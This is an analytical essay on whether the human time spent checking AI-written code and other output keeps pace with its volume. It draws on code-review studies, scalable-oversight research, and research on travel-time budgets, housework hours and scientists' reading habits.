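# Does the time people spend checking AI output grow as the output grows?

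## The question and how to measure an answer

AI systems write a growing share of the world's code, documents and analysis, and most organisations that use this work still expect people to check it. As the amount of work grows, the total time people spend checking it may grow in proportion, grow more slowly, or stay the same. In the last two cases, each piece gets less attention on average. Software development is a good place to study this because developers routinely check one another's changes and their tools record these checks.

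Suppose a team of ten developers produces 100 pull requests a week. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that colleagues read, comment on and accept or reject before it joins the main code. Each developer spends four hours of a 40-hour week reviewing, so the team spends 40 hours a week on review, or an average of 24 minutes per pull request. The team then adopts AI coding tools, and its output triples to 300 pull requests a week without hiring anyone. If everyone still reviews for four hours, the average drops to eight minutes. To keep the average at 24 minutes, each developer would have to review for 12 hours a week.

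*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company's volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of developers acting as reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. However, the company's records count reviews, not the hours spent on them.

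The question also matters to AI safety research on scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems with limited human judgement, including on tasks people cannot easily judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the problem as making good use of a "limited oversight budget". Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Most of the concern has been that AI output will be too difficult for people to judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human checkers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human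 oversight to large volumes.

### Terms and arithmetic

An item is one unit of work that awaits checking: a pull request, a document, an AI system's answer. Output volume, N, is the number of items (or the amount of code or text) that a group produces in a period. Review time, H, is the total human time that goes into checking that output in the same period. Dividing the second by the first gives scrutiny per item:

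s = H / N

Review time is the number of reviewers multiplied by the average hours each spends reviewing. In the example, ten reviewers spend four hours each, for a total of 40 hours.

How H responds to N is the review elasticity, e, the percentage rise in review time that goes with a one percent rise in output:

e = d ln H / d ln N

Because ln s = ln H − ln N, a one percent rise in output changes scrutiny per item by about e − 1 percent. If e is constant, s is proportional to N to the power (e − 1). Review time grows in proportion to output when the elasticity e is 1 and stays flat when e is 0. Values outside that range are also possible. For example, if people hand checking over to machines, review time could fall while output rises, which would make e negative.

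Here is the same ten-person team after a tenfold rise in output, to 1,000 pull requests a week:

| Review elasticity (e) | Team review hours per week | Hours per developer | Minutes per pull request | Scrutiny per item, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 | 2.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 126 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 252 | 25 | 15 | 63% |
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 24 | 100% |

When there are only two measurements, one before and one after, e is the logarithm of the growth factor for hours divided by the logarithm of the growth factor for output. The review hours at the company that He and colleagues studied are unknown, but if each reviewer had kept reviewing for as long as before, total review time would have grown 1.5 times while output grew 3.1 times. That would give an elasticity of about 0.36 and leave scrutiny per item at a little under half its old level. This kind of elasticity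 also reflects anything else that changed over the period, such as hiring or new review software, so it does not show that higher output caused people to review for longer.

The result depends heavily on the unit chosen for N. At the same company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If total lines grew in proportion, output measured in lines rose more than fivefold, and the elasticity in the calculation above falls from 0.36 to about 0.24. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year while lines per change rose 105.9%, so lines per developer roughly tripled. The better unit depends on what the reviewer has to do. Lines matter to a reviewer who must follow every one, but a reviewer who only needs to judge whether a change was a good idea may find a long change little harder than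 a short one.

Scrutiny per item is also an average over all items, including those nobody opens. An average of 24 minutes per pull request could mean 24 minutes on each, or 48 minutes on half of them and none on the rest. A team might choose the second arrangement deliberately, as in sampled review, where people check a chosen subset of items and draw conclusions about the others. A team might also start skipping items without deciding to, and the average would be the same.

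### The ceiling on hours

The bottom row of the table describes a team that does nothing but review. Each developer began with four hours of review in a 40-hour week, or 10% of working time, so tenfold growth fills the whole week. In general, someone who spends a share p of working time on review can increase that time by a factor of at most 1/p.

In practice, developers may start closer to the ceiling than that. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, and the median respondent reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. That is 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week, so review time could grow to between four and about seven times its current level before it filled the week. The survey went to people who had recently commented on a change, so it leaves out developers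 who rarely review and have more time to spare. But the practical limit is below 40 hours, because developers also have to decide what to build and instruct the AI tools that build it.

A team with a lower elasticity reaches the ceiling at a higher level of output. With e at 0.5, the ten-person team would fill its week only when output had grown a hundredfold, and each pull request would then get a tenth of its original time. Once a team of fixed size reaches the ceiling, its elasticity is zero, whatever it was before. An elasticity measured while output doubles is therefore a poor guide to what happens when output grows fiftyfold.

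Past the ceiling, an organisation has three options left. It can find more reviewers, have the existing ones work longer, or have them check faster. Only the number of reviewers has no obvious limit, although qualified people may be scarce. Going from 40 hours to 60 adds only 50% more review time. Faster checking adds no hours but gets more done in each one, and most scalable oversight methods depend on it.

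### Fixed time and time that grows too slowly

People who work with AI often describe human attention as fixed. Lopopolo (2026) calls human time and attention "the fixed constraint" in *Harness engineering*, an account of an OpenAI team that built a product entirely from AI-written code. The team grew from three engineers to seven over the period, so its total hours were not fixed. The claim makes more sense if it is about how much one person can attend to.

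Transport research has a useful distinction here, which grew out of a long argument over whether people keep their daily travel time constant. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or Not TTB, that is the Question*, follow an earlier author, Goodwin, in separating "expenditure" from "budget". Adapted to checking, a time expenditure is the time that observers find people spending on an activity, with no claim that it is stable. A time budget is a time expenditure that stays stable because people adjust their behaviour to keep it so. (The "oversight budget" of the safety literature is a different thing: it is simply the amount of oversight available.)

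If the ten-person team reviews for 40 hours a week both before and after its output triples, its review time is flat, but that alone doesn't show that it has a time budget. The hours might have stayed flat for some passing reason, such as a manager who had not yet noticed the backlog. If the team did have a 40-hour budget and a new tool halved the time a review takes, people would put the saved hours back into review, by reading more pull requests or reading them more closely. Without a budget, they might go back to writing code.

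Scrutiny per item falls as output grows whenever the elasticity e is below 1, and it falls more slowly the closer e is to 1. When e is 0, every doubling of output halves the scrutiny each item gets. When e is 0.8, every doubling cuts it by 13%, and four doublings cut it by 43%. So evidence that reviewers put in more hours than they did last year refutes a strictly fixed budget, but scrutiny per item still falls if output grew faster than the hours.

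### What stands in for minutes

Calculating e requires H, which hardly anyone publishes. Code review software records when someone opens a pull request, comments, approves or merges, but it does not usually record how long anyone spent looking at the code.

Some companies have measured how long reviewers spend looking at a change. In a post about speeding up its reviews, Meta (2022) distinguished "Time In Review", which is how long a change waits for reviewers to act, from "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at it. Meta tracked Eyeball Time as a safeguard, reasoning that careless approvals would reduce it, but the post gives no values for it. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), a review tool from SmartBear has recorded viewing time since 2006 to identify reviewers who looked too briefly for the size of the change. Viewing time is an imperfect measure,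 because a page can stay open while the reader is away, and someone who downloads a change to test it is still checking it with the page closed.

Most research therefore relies on proxies, and each has faults of its own.

Survey answers are the most direct measure of checking time. But Mokhtarian and Chen cite an argument from time-use research that people can give very inaccurate answers when asked for a single total, such as yesterday's travel time, because they have to add up many short episodes on the spot. The answer to "How many hours a week do you spend reviewing AI output?" is also a single total.

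Comments are easy to count. He et al. separate substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which a person approves without commenting. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, and comments should become rarer if the code improves or if an AI reviewer has already dealt with the small faults. Researchers also have to exclude comments written by software, which made up about half of all comment events at that company.

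The share of items that a person reviewed, often called coverage, counts a two-second click the same as a two-hour reading. It can also show a different trend from comment counts. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, the share with a human review held at about 80%, while human comments per thousand changed lines fell by roughly half. Coverage alone suggests that reviewing did not change. The drop in comments could come from reviewers reading less carefully, but also from longer changes that did not need proportionally more comments.

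Formal records can also miss some checking. A developer who reads through an AI tool's code before submitting it is reviewing it, and those hours belong in H even though no review system logs them. Newman and colleagues found that developers rated shifting review work onto code authors and tools among the most helpful ways to cope with AI-written code. Where teams do this, authors may be spending some of the time that no longer appears in reviewers' records.

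Waiting time is the proxy most likely to mislead, because it is measured in hours and so looks like a measure of effort. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) compared two review systems, Gerrit and Phabricator. The median first response took four to five hours. On Phabricator, the median time to acceptance was 16 hours, but the median time to merge was 52 hours, so much of the elapsed time came after the reviewers had finished. Measures named for review can also include time not spent reviewing. The "review lead" in He and colleagues' data runs from the first human review until the pull request merges or closes, which includes time the author spends on revisions. "Diff review wall time", which Adams and colleagues use at Meta, includes both the time a change waits for review and the time it is under review.

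Waiting time can even move in the opposite direction to reading time. When changes arrive faster than reviewers clear them, a queue forms, and each new change waits longer even if someone then reads it only briefly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, while comments on specific lines fell by 22% per review and approvals became more common. Yu and colleagues think these changes more likely reflect longer queues and less active inspection than closer scrutiny, so using the delay to measure reading time would probably be misleading.

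### Less time and worse checking

Reviewers can spend less time on each item without letting more errors through if they have better tools or the work contains fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the AI-written code improved during their study. Conversely, a reviewer who still spends 24 minutes on every change is checking less thoroughly if the changes have become twice as long and harder to follow.

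Judging the quality of checking requires a separate measurement, ideally the share of flawed items that reviewers catch. Field records seldom contain this share because nobody knows how many items were flawed. Researchers instead use later signs of trouble, such as how often developers undo a change. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the rate of reversals stayed flat. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the remaining checking was good enough, because developers can only reverse mistakes that someone has noticed.

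## Daily travel time as the model of a fixed time budget

The best-known case for a fixed time budget comes from transport research. Surveys have often found that when vehicles get faster and roads improve, people travel farther and their average daily travel time hardly changes. If checking worked the same way, a team with faster review tools would spend as many hours reviewing as before.

Mokhtarian and Chen credit J. C. Tanner, writing in Britain in 1961, as perhaps the first to suggest a stable travel time budget. Yacov Zahavi, an analyst who did research for the World Bank and the US Department of Transportation, made the idea prominent. In *Traveltime budgets and mobility in urban areas* (1974), he tested whether people who make trips have a stable daily time budget for them, and worked out what such a budget would mean for transport planning. Planners at the time forecast traffic from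 the number of trips people made. In *Equilibrium between travel demand system supply and urban structure* (1977), Zahavi objected that this number changes with city size. A driver who makes six trips a day in a small town might make three after moving to a large city. Daily travel time looked more stable, at about 1.1 hours per traveller, door to door.

### How speed turns into distance

Distance is speed multiplied by time:

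d = v × t

If t stays the same, d has to rise in proportion to v. Zahavi showed this happening among car travellers in Washington and in the Twin Cities, the metropolitan area around Minneapolis and Saint Paul:

| Car travellers | Speed (km/h) | Distance per day (km) | Trips per day | Time per day (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1955 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 3.07 | 1.09 |
| Washington, 1968 | 23.3 | 25.9 | 3.16 | 1.11 |
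| Twin Cities, 1958 | 21.5 | 24.5 | 3.62 | 1.14 |
| Twin Cities, 1970 | 28.5 | 32.3 | 3.84 | 1.13 |

In the Twin Cities, travel speed rose by a third between 1958 and 1970. At the 1970 speed, the average traveller could have covered the 1958 distance in about 52 minutes and saved 17 minutes a day. But distance also rose by about a third, and daily travel time stayed at 68 minutes. The number of trips rose only 6%, so people spent most of the saved time on longer trips. Longer trips may also have caused some of the rise in speed, since people who move to the suburbs drive farther and use faster roads.

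The budget did not hold for everyone. Washington's public transport users, who travelled at only 10 to 11 km/h, spent 1.27 hours a day travelling in 1955 and 1.42 hours in 1968. Zahavi argued that people need to make at least two trips a day and will exceed the budget if they have to.

Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, extended the claim to most of recorded history. Someone who walks at 5 km/h for an hour a day, out and back, can reach places up to 2.5 km from home. A circle of that radius covers about 20 square kilometres, close to the average territory of a Greek village. According to Marchetti, the walls of large ancient cities were never more than 5 km across. Berlin still had a radius of 2.5 km in 1800. Its radius then grew to about 20 km as horse trams, electric trams, underground trains and cars arrived. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers that distance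 in half an hour. Marchetti's explanation was that people instinctively want a large territory but also want to limit the time they spend exposed outside their "cave".

Maps and city walls are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show how far a settlement extended but not how long its inhabitants walked each day. Marchetti relied on Zahavi's work for travel times, so the villages and walls are at most consistent with the one-hour figure.

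The mechanism can work without an instinct or even a budget. Mokhtarian and Chen point out that someone who weighs a destination's appeal against the travel time will choose more distant places when travel becomes faster, if those places are better. Under a true budget, people also dislike spending more or less total time travelling than usual. Researchers cannot easily tell the two explanations apart using surveys of total travel time.

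### How stable the averages are

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption* (Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues, 2025), which combined national time-use surveys from 2000 to 2019 with labour statistics for 43 countries, home to 4.4 billion people. Average travel time was 1.27 hours a day, with a standard deviation between countries of 0.21 hours. Personal travel made up 1.11 hours of the average, and the rest was travel for pay, such as driving a bus or lorry.

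Daily travel time did not vary significantly with income. People in rich countries, with cars and fast trains, spent about as long travelling as people in poor countries, who mostly walked, cycled or took the bus. This comparison between countries does not show whether the same people's travel time changes when they can travel faster. Repeated surveys in some of the countries showed no significant trend over time either.

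However, the national averages ranged from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 hours in South Korea. Hunter-Batal and colleagues therefore reject the idea of a constant budget and describe a "central tendency". They think fatigue and frustration limit how long people travel, while a desire to get out of the house keeps travel time above zero. *Regularities in travel demand and supply* (Schafer, 2000) had earlier compared about 30 travel surveys from more than ten countries and called the stability "rather rough".

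To learn whether individuals keep to a budget, researchers have to follow the same people for years. Moutou, Longden and colleagues (2015), in a University of Sydney working paper, describe a panel that did this in four Australian cities between 2005 and 2012. Its members carried GPS devices, usually for 15 days at a time, because people tend to round travel times up when they report them from memory. The Sydney research group that ran the panel found that people's average travel time was stable for up to eight years, at almost exactly the level earlier surveys had suggested. But only 29 of the 620 households took part in five or more rounds. The panel's members were also not an ordinary sample, because it existed to evaluate programmes that encouraged people to change how they travelled.

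Another GPS study, *Understanding the variability of daily travel-time expenditures using GPS trajectory data* (Gallotti, Bazzani and Rambaldi, 2015), found instead that drivers' daily travel time varied significantly between 24 Italian cities and between groups of drivers within a city.

Mokhtarian and Chen reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant "except, perhaps, at the most aggregate level". Most studies found that employed people spend more time travelling than unemployed people. One found that men in full-time jobs travelled for about three times as long as retired women. Higher income increased travel time in some places and reduced it in others. In a twelve-country study from the 1960s, averages ranged from 39 to 90 minutes, which the study still called a "remarkably narrow range".

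Mokhtarian and Chen also question how Zahavi measured travel. He averaged over travellers, meaning people who made at least one motorised trip during the survey, because this average was stable and the average over the whole population was not. Mokhtarian and Chen object that choosing a measure for its stability, without an independent reason to prefer it, amounts to keeping the results that fit.

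One study in the review comes close to directly testing whether individuals have a fixed travel time budget. If they did, someone whose commute became ten minutes shorter would spend those ten minutes on other travel. Fujii and colleagues (1997) estimated that about seven of the minutes would go to activities at home, two to activities elsewhere and less than half a minute to travel. This estimate comes from a statistical model, not an experiment, but it does not support such a budget.

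Average travel time can also be stable because of how people's weeks are organised. Longden (2016), in *The regularity and irregularity of travel*, analysed American time-use diaries from 2005 to 2012 and found that travel for work was regular, while travel for leisure varied much more. The overall average stayed similar from year to year because there are many workdays and their travel times are steady. On this account, much of the stability comes from fixed homes, fixed workplaces and the five-day week, and people need not be aiming for a particular total. Ahmed and Stopher (2014), in *Seventy minutes plus or minus 10*, another review, concluded that the cause of the regularity was still unknown.

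### When travel time changed

One version of the theory, the "rational locator" hypothesis, covers only commuting. It proposes that people keep their commute times about the same by changing where they live or work. In metropolitan Washington, the average commute for people driving alone took the same time in 1957, 1968 and 1988, although distances and congestion had grown. Levinson and Wu (2005) added data from 1994 in *The rational locator reexamined*. Washington's commute times had still hardly changed within the original boundaries, but they had risen when the growing outer suburbs were included. In the Twin Cities, commute times rose markedly between 1990 and 2000 with either set of boundaries. Levinson and Wu rejected the theory of personal commuting budgets.

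Total travel time in the United States has changed too, and it began to fall well before remote work became common. SSTI, a transport policy group, summarises research which found that Americans travelled for more than 10 hours a week in the early 1990s and later for less than 8.5. The pandemic then brought a much sharper drop. Polzin, Batur and Pendyala (2025), in *Emerging Travel Behavior Insights From 2024 National Surveys and Count Data*, tracked the American Time Use Survey through 2024. The table gives their figures for people aged 15 and over, and the last column divides the average by the share of people who travelled that day:

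| Year | Minutes per person per day | Share who travelled that day | Minutes per traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 75.3 | 86.5% | 87 |
| 2019 | 69.4 | 81.4% | 85 |
| 2020 | 48.4 | 68.2% | 71 |
| 2024 | 61.0 | 75.6% | 81 |

In 2024, travel time per person was still 12% below its 2019 level. Over the same five years, the share of full-time workers who worked from home on the day of the survey rose from 7.8% to 20.1%. Remote work explains only part of the drop, because people also made fewer trips to shop and to see others. Polzin and colleagues think online communication is replacing some of these trips.

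The last column shows how much the choice of average matters. Between 2003 and 2024, travel time fell by 19% per person but only 7% per traveller. Most of the change came from people who did not go out at all, and an average over travellers leaves them out.

The Twin Cities, one of Zahavi's clearest examples, now have a much longer record of travel time. In *Trends in Twin Cities Travel Behavior, 1970–2023*, Levinson (2026) recovered the 1970 survey and compared it with later ones. Among adults who worked on the day of the survey, travel time rose from 70.5 minutes in 1970 to 90.7 in 2019, then fell to 54.4 in 2023. An earlier study in Mokhtarian and Chen's review had found travel time in the region "essentially constant" between 1970 and 1990, whereas Levinson's figures for workers rise by 13 minutes over the same period. Survey methods changed from home interviews in 1970 to a smartphone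 app in recent years, so small differences mean little, but the fall of 36 minutes after 2019 is large.

People saved this time without working less. Levinson found that total work, including work at home, was 501 minutes a day in 2019 and 514 in 2023. Work had moved into the home, and many of the journeys to it had disappeared. In the 1960s, faster roads reduced the time each kilometre took, and people travelled farther. Remote work instead removed the reason for some trips, and by 2023 people had not added enough other travel to bring total travel time back to its earlier level.

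### From travel to checking

In review, the number of items checked corresponds to distance, and the number checked per hour corresponds to speed. Suppose the ten-person team from the earlier example gets a tool that lets a reviewer learn in 12 minutes what used to take 24. If review behaves like travel, the team still spends 40 hours reviewing and gets through 200 pull requests at 12 minutes each. It uses the time saved to check more items rather than to read each one more closely.

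A time budget fixes only the total hours, so the team could also keep spending 24 minutes on each of 100 pull requests and examine them twice as thoroughly. Zahavi's Twin Cities travellers made hardly any more trips but went farther on each. If a pull request corresponds to a trip, this would suggest that the team would read each one more closely.

Which of these happens probably depends on what people gain from it. A driver who goes farther gets to a job or shop that is worth the distance. A reviewer who reads more closely may find a mistake or nothing, and colleagues will notice mainly whether their own changes are still waiting. When AI tools keep the queue full, reviewers seem more likely to use the saved time to pass more items than to read more closely.

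The time people spend checking could also fall. Hunter-Batal and colleagues contrast travel with farming, which takes about 1.5 hours per person per day in low-income countries and a couple of minutes in the richest. Machines made farm work faster, and people spent less time on it, presumably because they need only so much food. Review time might fall in the same way in a team whose output had stopped growing, but while output is growing quickly, there is always more to check.

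The review elasticity e describes how checking time changes when there is more to check, whereas the travel evidence mostly shows how travel time changes when each hour achieves more. The nearest equivalent in travel to having more to check may be living in a larger city, with more places to go. Zahavi reported that car travellers averaged 0.72 hours a day in Hull and 0.75 in London, which had about 25 times as many people. Another British study, which Mokhtarian and Chen cite, found a larger gap, with Londoners travelling 68 minutes a day and people elsewhere 56 to 60. In both studies, travel time grew far less than the number of possible destinations.

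But many software teams require someone to approve every change, whereas nobody has to visit every shop in London. In that respect, reviewers are more like Washington's bus passengers, who exceeded the usual travel time because they had trips they needed to make. If so, review hours should rise once the required approvals no longer fit into the usual time. However, reviewers can shorten their work by paying less attention, which bus passengers can't do. The system will still record an approval given after a few seconds, so requiring approval guarantees very little review time.

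Another difference is who decides the hours. Travellers have a lot of choice about where to live, where to work and how far to go in their free time, at least over several years. Review is part of a paid job, and a manager can ask someone to do more or less of it. Fatigue still limits how long people can review well, but an employer with other priorities may set the hours well below that limit.

Paid travel offers a partial check on this objection, since employers largely decide its amount. Hunter-Batal and colleagues found that it also had no significant trend with national income. It averaged 0.16 hours a day, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so relative to its average it varied more between countries than personal travel did. However, this average covers the whole population, most of whom do not drive for a living. It depends on how many drivers employers hire as well as how long each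 one drives, so it is weak evidence on whether a driver has a time budget.

The same problem applies to review, because organisations can give it to other people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the growing number of reviewers would have raised total review time even if each reviewer had kept to a strict personal budget. With fixed personal budgets, the limit on a team's total review time depends on how many qualified people the organisation can find.

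Organisations can also have software do the review. An AI reviewer that approves changes by itself removes the need for a person to review them, much as working from home removes the need to commute. It could therefore reduce review hours even as output grows. A tool that only helps a person read faster is more like a faster road, and could leave review hours unchanged. A company that introduced both at once would find it hard to tell which had changed its hours.

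A stable average also wouldn't show how the checking is distributed. A team of ten averages four hours of review per person each week if everyone does four hours, but also if two people do 16 hours each and the other eight do one hour each. The average is the same even if the two heavy reviewers are overloaded. As with travel, the average also depends on who is counted. If some developers stop reviewing, the average among those who still review can hold steady while the team's total falls.

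Travel patterns have also had much longer to adjust. Berlin took well over a century to grow to its present radius, and people change homes and jobs only every few years. Output at the company in He and colleagues' study tripled in little more than a year. When travel conditions changed suddenly in 2020, average travel time changed a lot and had not returned to its old level four years later. So even if review hours tend towards some usual level in the long run, they may be far from it while AI output is growing fastest.

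Finally, review hours could be flat without anyone having a preferred amount. Mokhtarian and Chen discuss one possible explanation for travel time, that people travel for an hour or two a day because that is the time left after sleep, work, meals and other necessities. Review may similarly get the time developers have left after writing code and attending meetings. In that case, review hours would stay flat only while those other tasks took as long as before. AI coding tools reduce the time needed to write code, so they could free up time for review as well as increase the need for it. Review hours that had been steady for years might then rise until developers found other uses for the time or reached the limit of their working week.

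## Working hours, housework, reading and email when volume rises

Review hours have to come out of the working week, which can't get much longer. In *The global human day*, Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) combined time-use surveys and labour statistics from more than 140 countries. Averaged over everyone, including children and retired people, economic work takes about 2.6 hours a day, equivalent to a 41-hour week for each person in the labour force.

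What people do within those hours varies a lot. People in richer countries spend far less of the day farming and about 0.4 hours more on what Fajzel and colleagues call "allocation". This covers retail, finance, law, accounting, government and shopping, which help decide who gets what but do not make anything. Allocation is probably the closest category to checking, although most of it is not checking. Income per person is dozens of times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. If allocation time had grown in proportion to income, people in the poorest countries would spend only about a minute a day on it. So this kind of work grows with output, but much more slowly.

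Time saved on one activity does not necessarily go to the activity with the largest backlog. Pabilonia and Vernon (2025) compared American time diaries from 2017–18 and 2023–24 in *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time*. Working from home saved people about 55 minutes of commuting a day, and in the later period they spent that time on leisure, sleep and household chores. Among all employees, men's time on work and related activities fell from 6.44 to 6.12 hours a day, and women's did not change significantly. But employees can choose how to use saved commuting time, while an employer has a say in how they use an hour saved on coding.

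### Housework after the appliances arrived

In *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American in 1974, the sociologist Joann Vanek argued that women without paid jobs were spending just as much time on housework as women had about 50 years earlier. Most American homes had gotten electricity, running water and household appliances between 1900 and 1950, and many people had expected housework to take less time as a result.

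Ramey (2008) went back to Vanek's sources in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*. Starting in the 1920s, researchers for the US Department of Agriculture had asked more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, to record everything they did for seven days. The women averaged about 52 hours of housework a week, and those with plumbing and appliances spent as long on it as those without. A national survey in 1965 found a similar total, but housewives spent less time on cooking and clothes and more on looking after others, shopping, travel and managing the household.

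The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances made housework less exhausting without making it shorter. She wrote in American Heritage that housewives as late as 1980 worked about as many hours as their mothers and grandmothers had. In her account, a housewife in 1950 could provide alone a standard of health and cleanliness that had needed a staff of three or four in 1850. The economic historian Joel Mokyr proposed that standards rose because people were learning about germs and nutrition while appliances were spreading, so they wanted cleaner homes and better meals.

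Both explanations involve a household that produces more in the same time. Ramey also uses a simple economic model to show that better equipment need not save time at all. In the model, a household combines equipment and hours of work to produce meals, clean clothes and so on. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily equipment can take the place of labour. When equipment gets cheaper:

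- if ε is above 1, people spend less time on housework relative to paid work;
- if ε equals 1, the ratio does not change;
- if ε is below 1, people spend more time on housework relative to paid work.

Ramey's rough estimate from a century of data was 0.8, close to the value at which the ratio stays the same. A review tool may similarly create as much work as it saves if it finds suspicious lines but a person still has to decide about each one.

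Later research revised Vanek's findings. Ramey adjusted the early diaries to represent the country better and estimated hours for everyone else, including men and children. Women aged 18 to 64 spent 47 hours a week on housework in 1900, 41 in 1965 and 29 in 2005. About half of the fall came in the decade after 1965, and Ramey notes that the economists Aguiar and Hurst had also found that drop. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week over the century. The average for the whole population rose slightly, from 16.4 to 18.5 hours a week, partly because children, who do little housework, had become a smaller share of it.

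So the total stayed almost flat while the work moved between people. Some of it had also moved from servants to household members. Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week per household in 1900 and one by 1950. Time diaries kept only by housewives would not show either shift, just as the records of a team's official reviewers do not show the checking that authors do.

How flat the total looks also depends on which tasks count as housework. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) analysed many of the original diaries, which had survived in the US National Archives, and more recent ones. They found that the time rural women spent cooking and cleaning kept falling over 85 years, though increases in childcare and shopping offset part of the fall. They regard this as refuting Vanek. In *Is Anyone Doing the Housework*, Bianchi, Milkie and colleagues (2000)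 also left out childcare and shopping, and found that the national total had declined steadily since 1965.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Ramey attributes the small fall in housewives' hours before 1965 to changes in family size, children's ages and education. Gershuny and Harms attribute most of the changes over the longer period they studied to changes in behaviour, partly because of labour-saving technology.

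Married men have taken over only a small part of the housework that married women stopped doing. According to the World Economic Forum's *Teen boys and girls in the US now do equal amounts of housework* (2020), married women's weekly chores fell from 26.9 hours in 1983 to 15.4 in 2015, while married men's rose from 6.4 to 7.8. The combined total fell by 30%, and married women's paid work rose by about nine hours a week over the same period. The figures exclude childcare and work done by cleaning services, so couples may have paid others to do some of the chores they stopped doing.

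Nobody has a good measure of how much housework households produced, so its elasticity can't be calculated directly, but household size is a possible substitute for output. Ramey's estimates for 1965 imply that a housewife without children worked about 43 hours a week at home, and one with two children aged five or over about 50. In a household with two adults, the children double the number of people to look after but add only 15% to her hours, an elasticity of about 0.2. If the younger child was under five, the elasticity rises to about 0.36. Housework may be a poor guide to checking AI output, though, because cooking for four takes much less than twice as long as cooking for two, while two unrelated pull requests may well take twice as long to read as one.

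### Scientists' reading

Reading research papers is closer to review, because an expert has to understand and judge someone else's work. The number of papers has also grown for decades. The longest record of how scientists responded comes from surveys by the information scientists Carol Tenopir and Donald King. King began the surveys in 1977, and later rounds kept nearly the same questions.

Tenopir, King and colleagues (2009), in *Electronic Journals and Changes in Scholarly Article Seeking and Reading Patterns*, describe the method. Academics estimate how many articles they read in the past month, counting only those where they went beyond the abstract into the body of the text. They then answer detailed questions about the last article they read, including how long it took. People can probably remember one recent reading better than a month's total. Multiplying the yearly number of readings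 by the average time per reading gives total hours. The table covers academics in science, medicine, technology and social science, and takes its last row from Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015), in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*:

| Survey year | Readings per person per year | Minutes per reading | Total hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 2005 | 280 | 31 | 144 |
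| 2012 | 264 | 31 | 135 |

Between 1977 and 2005, the number of readings rose by 87%, while total reading time rose by only 20%, an elasticity of about 0.3. The time per reading fell by 35%.

Time per distinct article fell more than time per reading, because academics also went back to articles less often. From 1977 to the mid-1990s, only about 60% of readings were first readings, compared with 73% in 2005. That works out to roughly 90 different articles a year in 1977 and 204 in 2005. Total time per article, including later readings, fell from about 80 minutes to 42. A code review record that counted only the first look at each change would miss the time saved by going back to changes less often.

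These calculations use the number of articles people chose to read, but the number published is a better equivalent of output volume, since a reviewer's queue includes changes that nobody has opened yet. Tenopir and colleagues describe much of the extra reading as "running in place", because academics had to read more just to cover the same proportion of the literature. The number of articles read rose 87% over 28 years, or about 2.3% a year. If the literature grew faster than that, each academic was reading a shrinking share of it. At 3% a year, for example, the literature would have grown 2.3 times, and the elasticity of reading time with respect to published work would be about 0.22.

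In 2005, academics also spent about five minutes browsing or searching for each article they found that way, or around 15 hours a year. Searching is analogous to a reviewer deciding which changes to open. Online access saved academics about seven hours a year in getting hold of articles.

People may still read carefully when they spend less time on each article. In 2005, academics said they had read 43% of articles "with great care" and another 51% with attention to the main points. Tenopir and colleagues found that these answers had hardly changed since 1977 and concluded that people were not reading less carefully. Better searching may have helped readers find the relevant parts sooner. But the academics were judging their own reading, and someone used to half-hour readings may call one careful that would have seemed quick in 1977. Testing what readers had understood would provide stronger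 evidence.

Some academics also spend much more time reading than others. Those who had recently received an award or other recognition read for 166 hours a year, compared with 133 for the rest. Medical academics had the most readings, 414 a year, and spent only 25 minutes on each, for a total of about 170 hours. The overall average of 144 hours is therefore not an upper limit on reading time.

The 2012 survey was the first in which the number of readings did not rise. Early press reports described a decline, but The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less* (2014) pointed out that the result was not statistically different from 2005, and questioned whether even the corrected description, a levelling off, was accurate. The fall from 144 hours to 135 could easily be due to differences in who answered, since the response rate was under 8%, compared with over 60% in 1977, and different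 universities took part.

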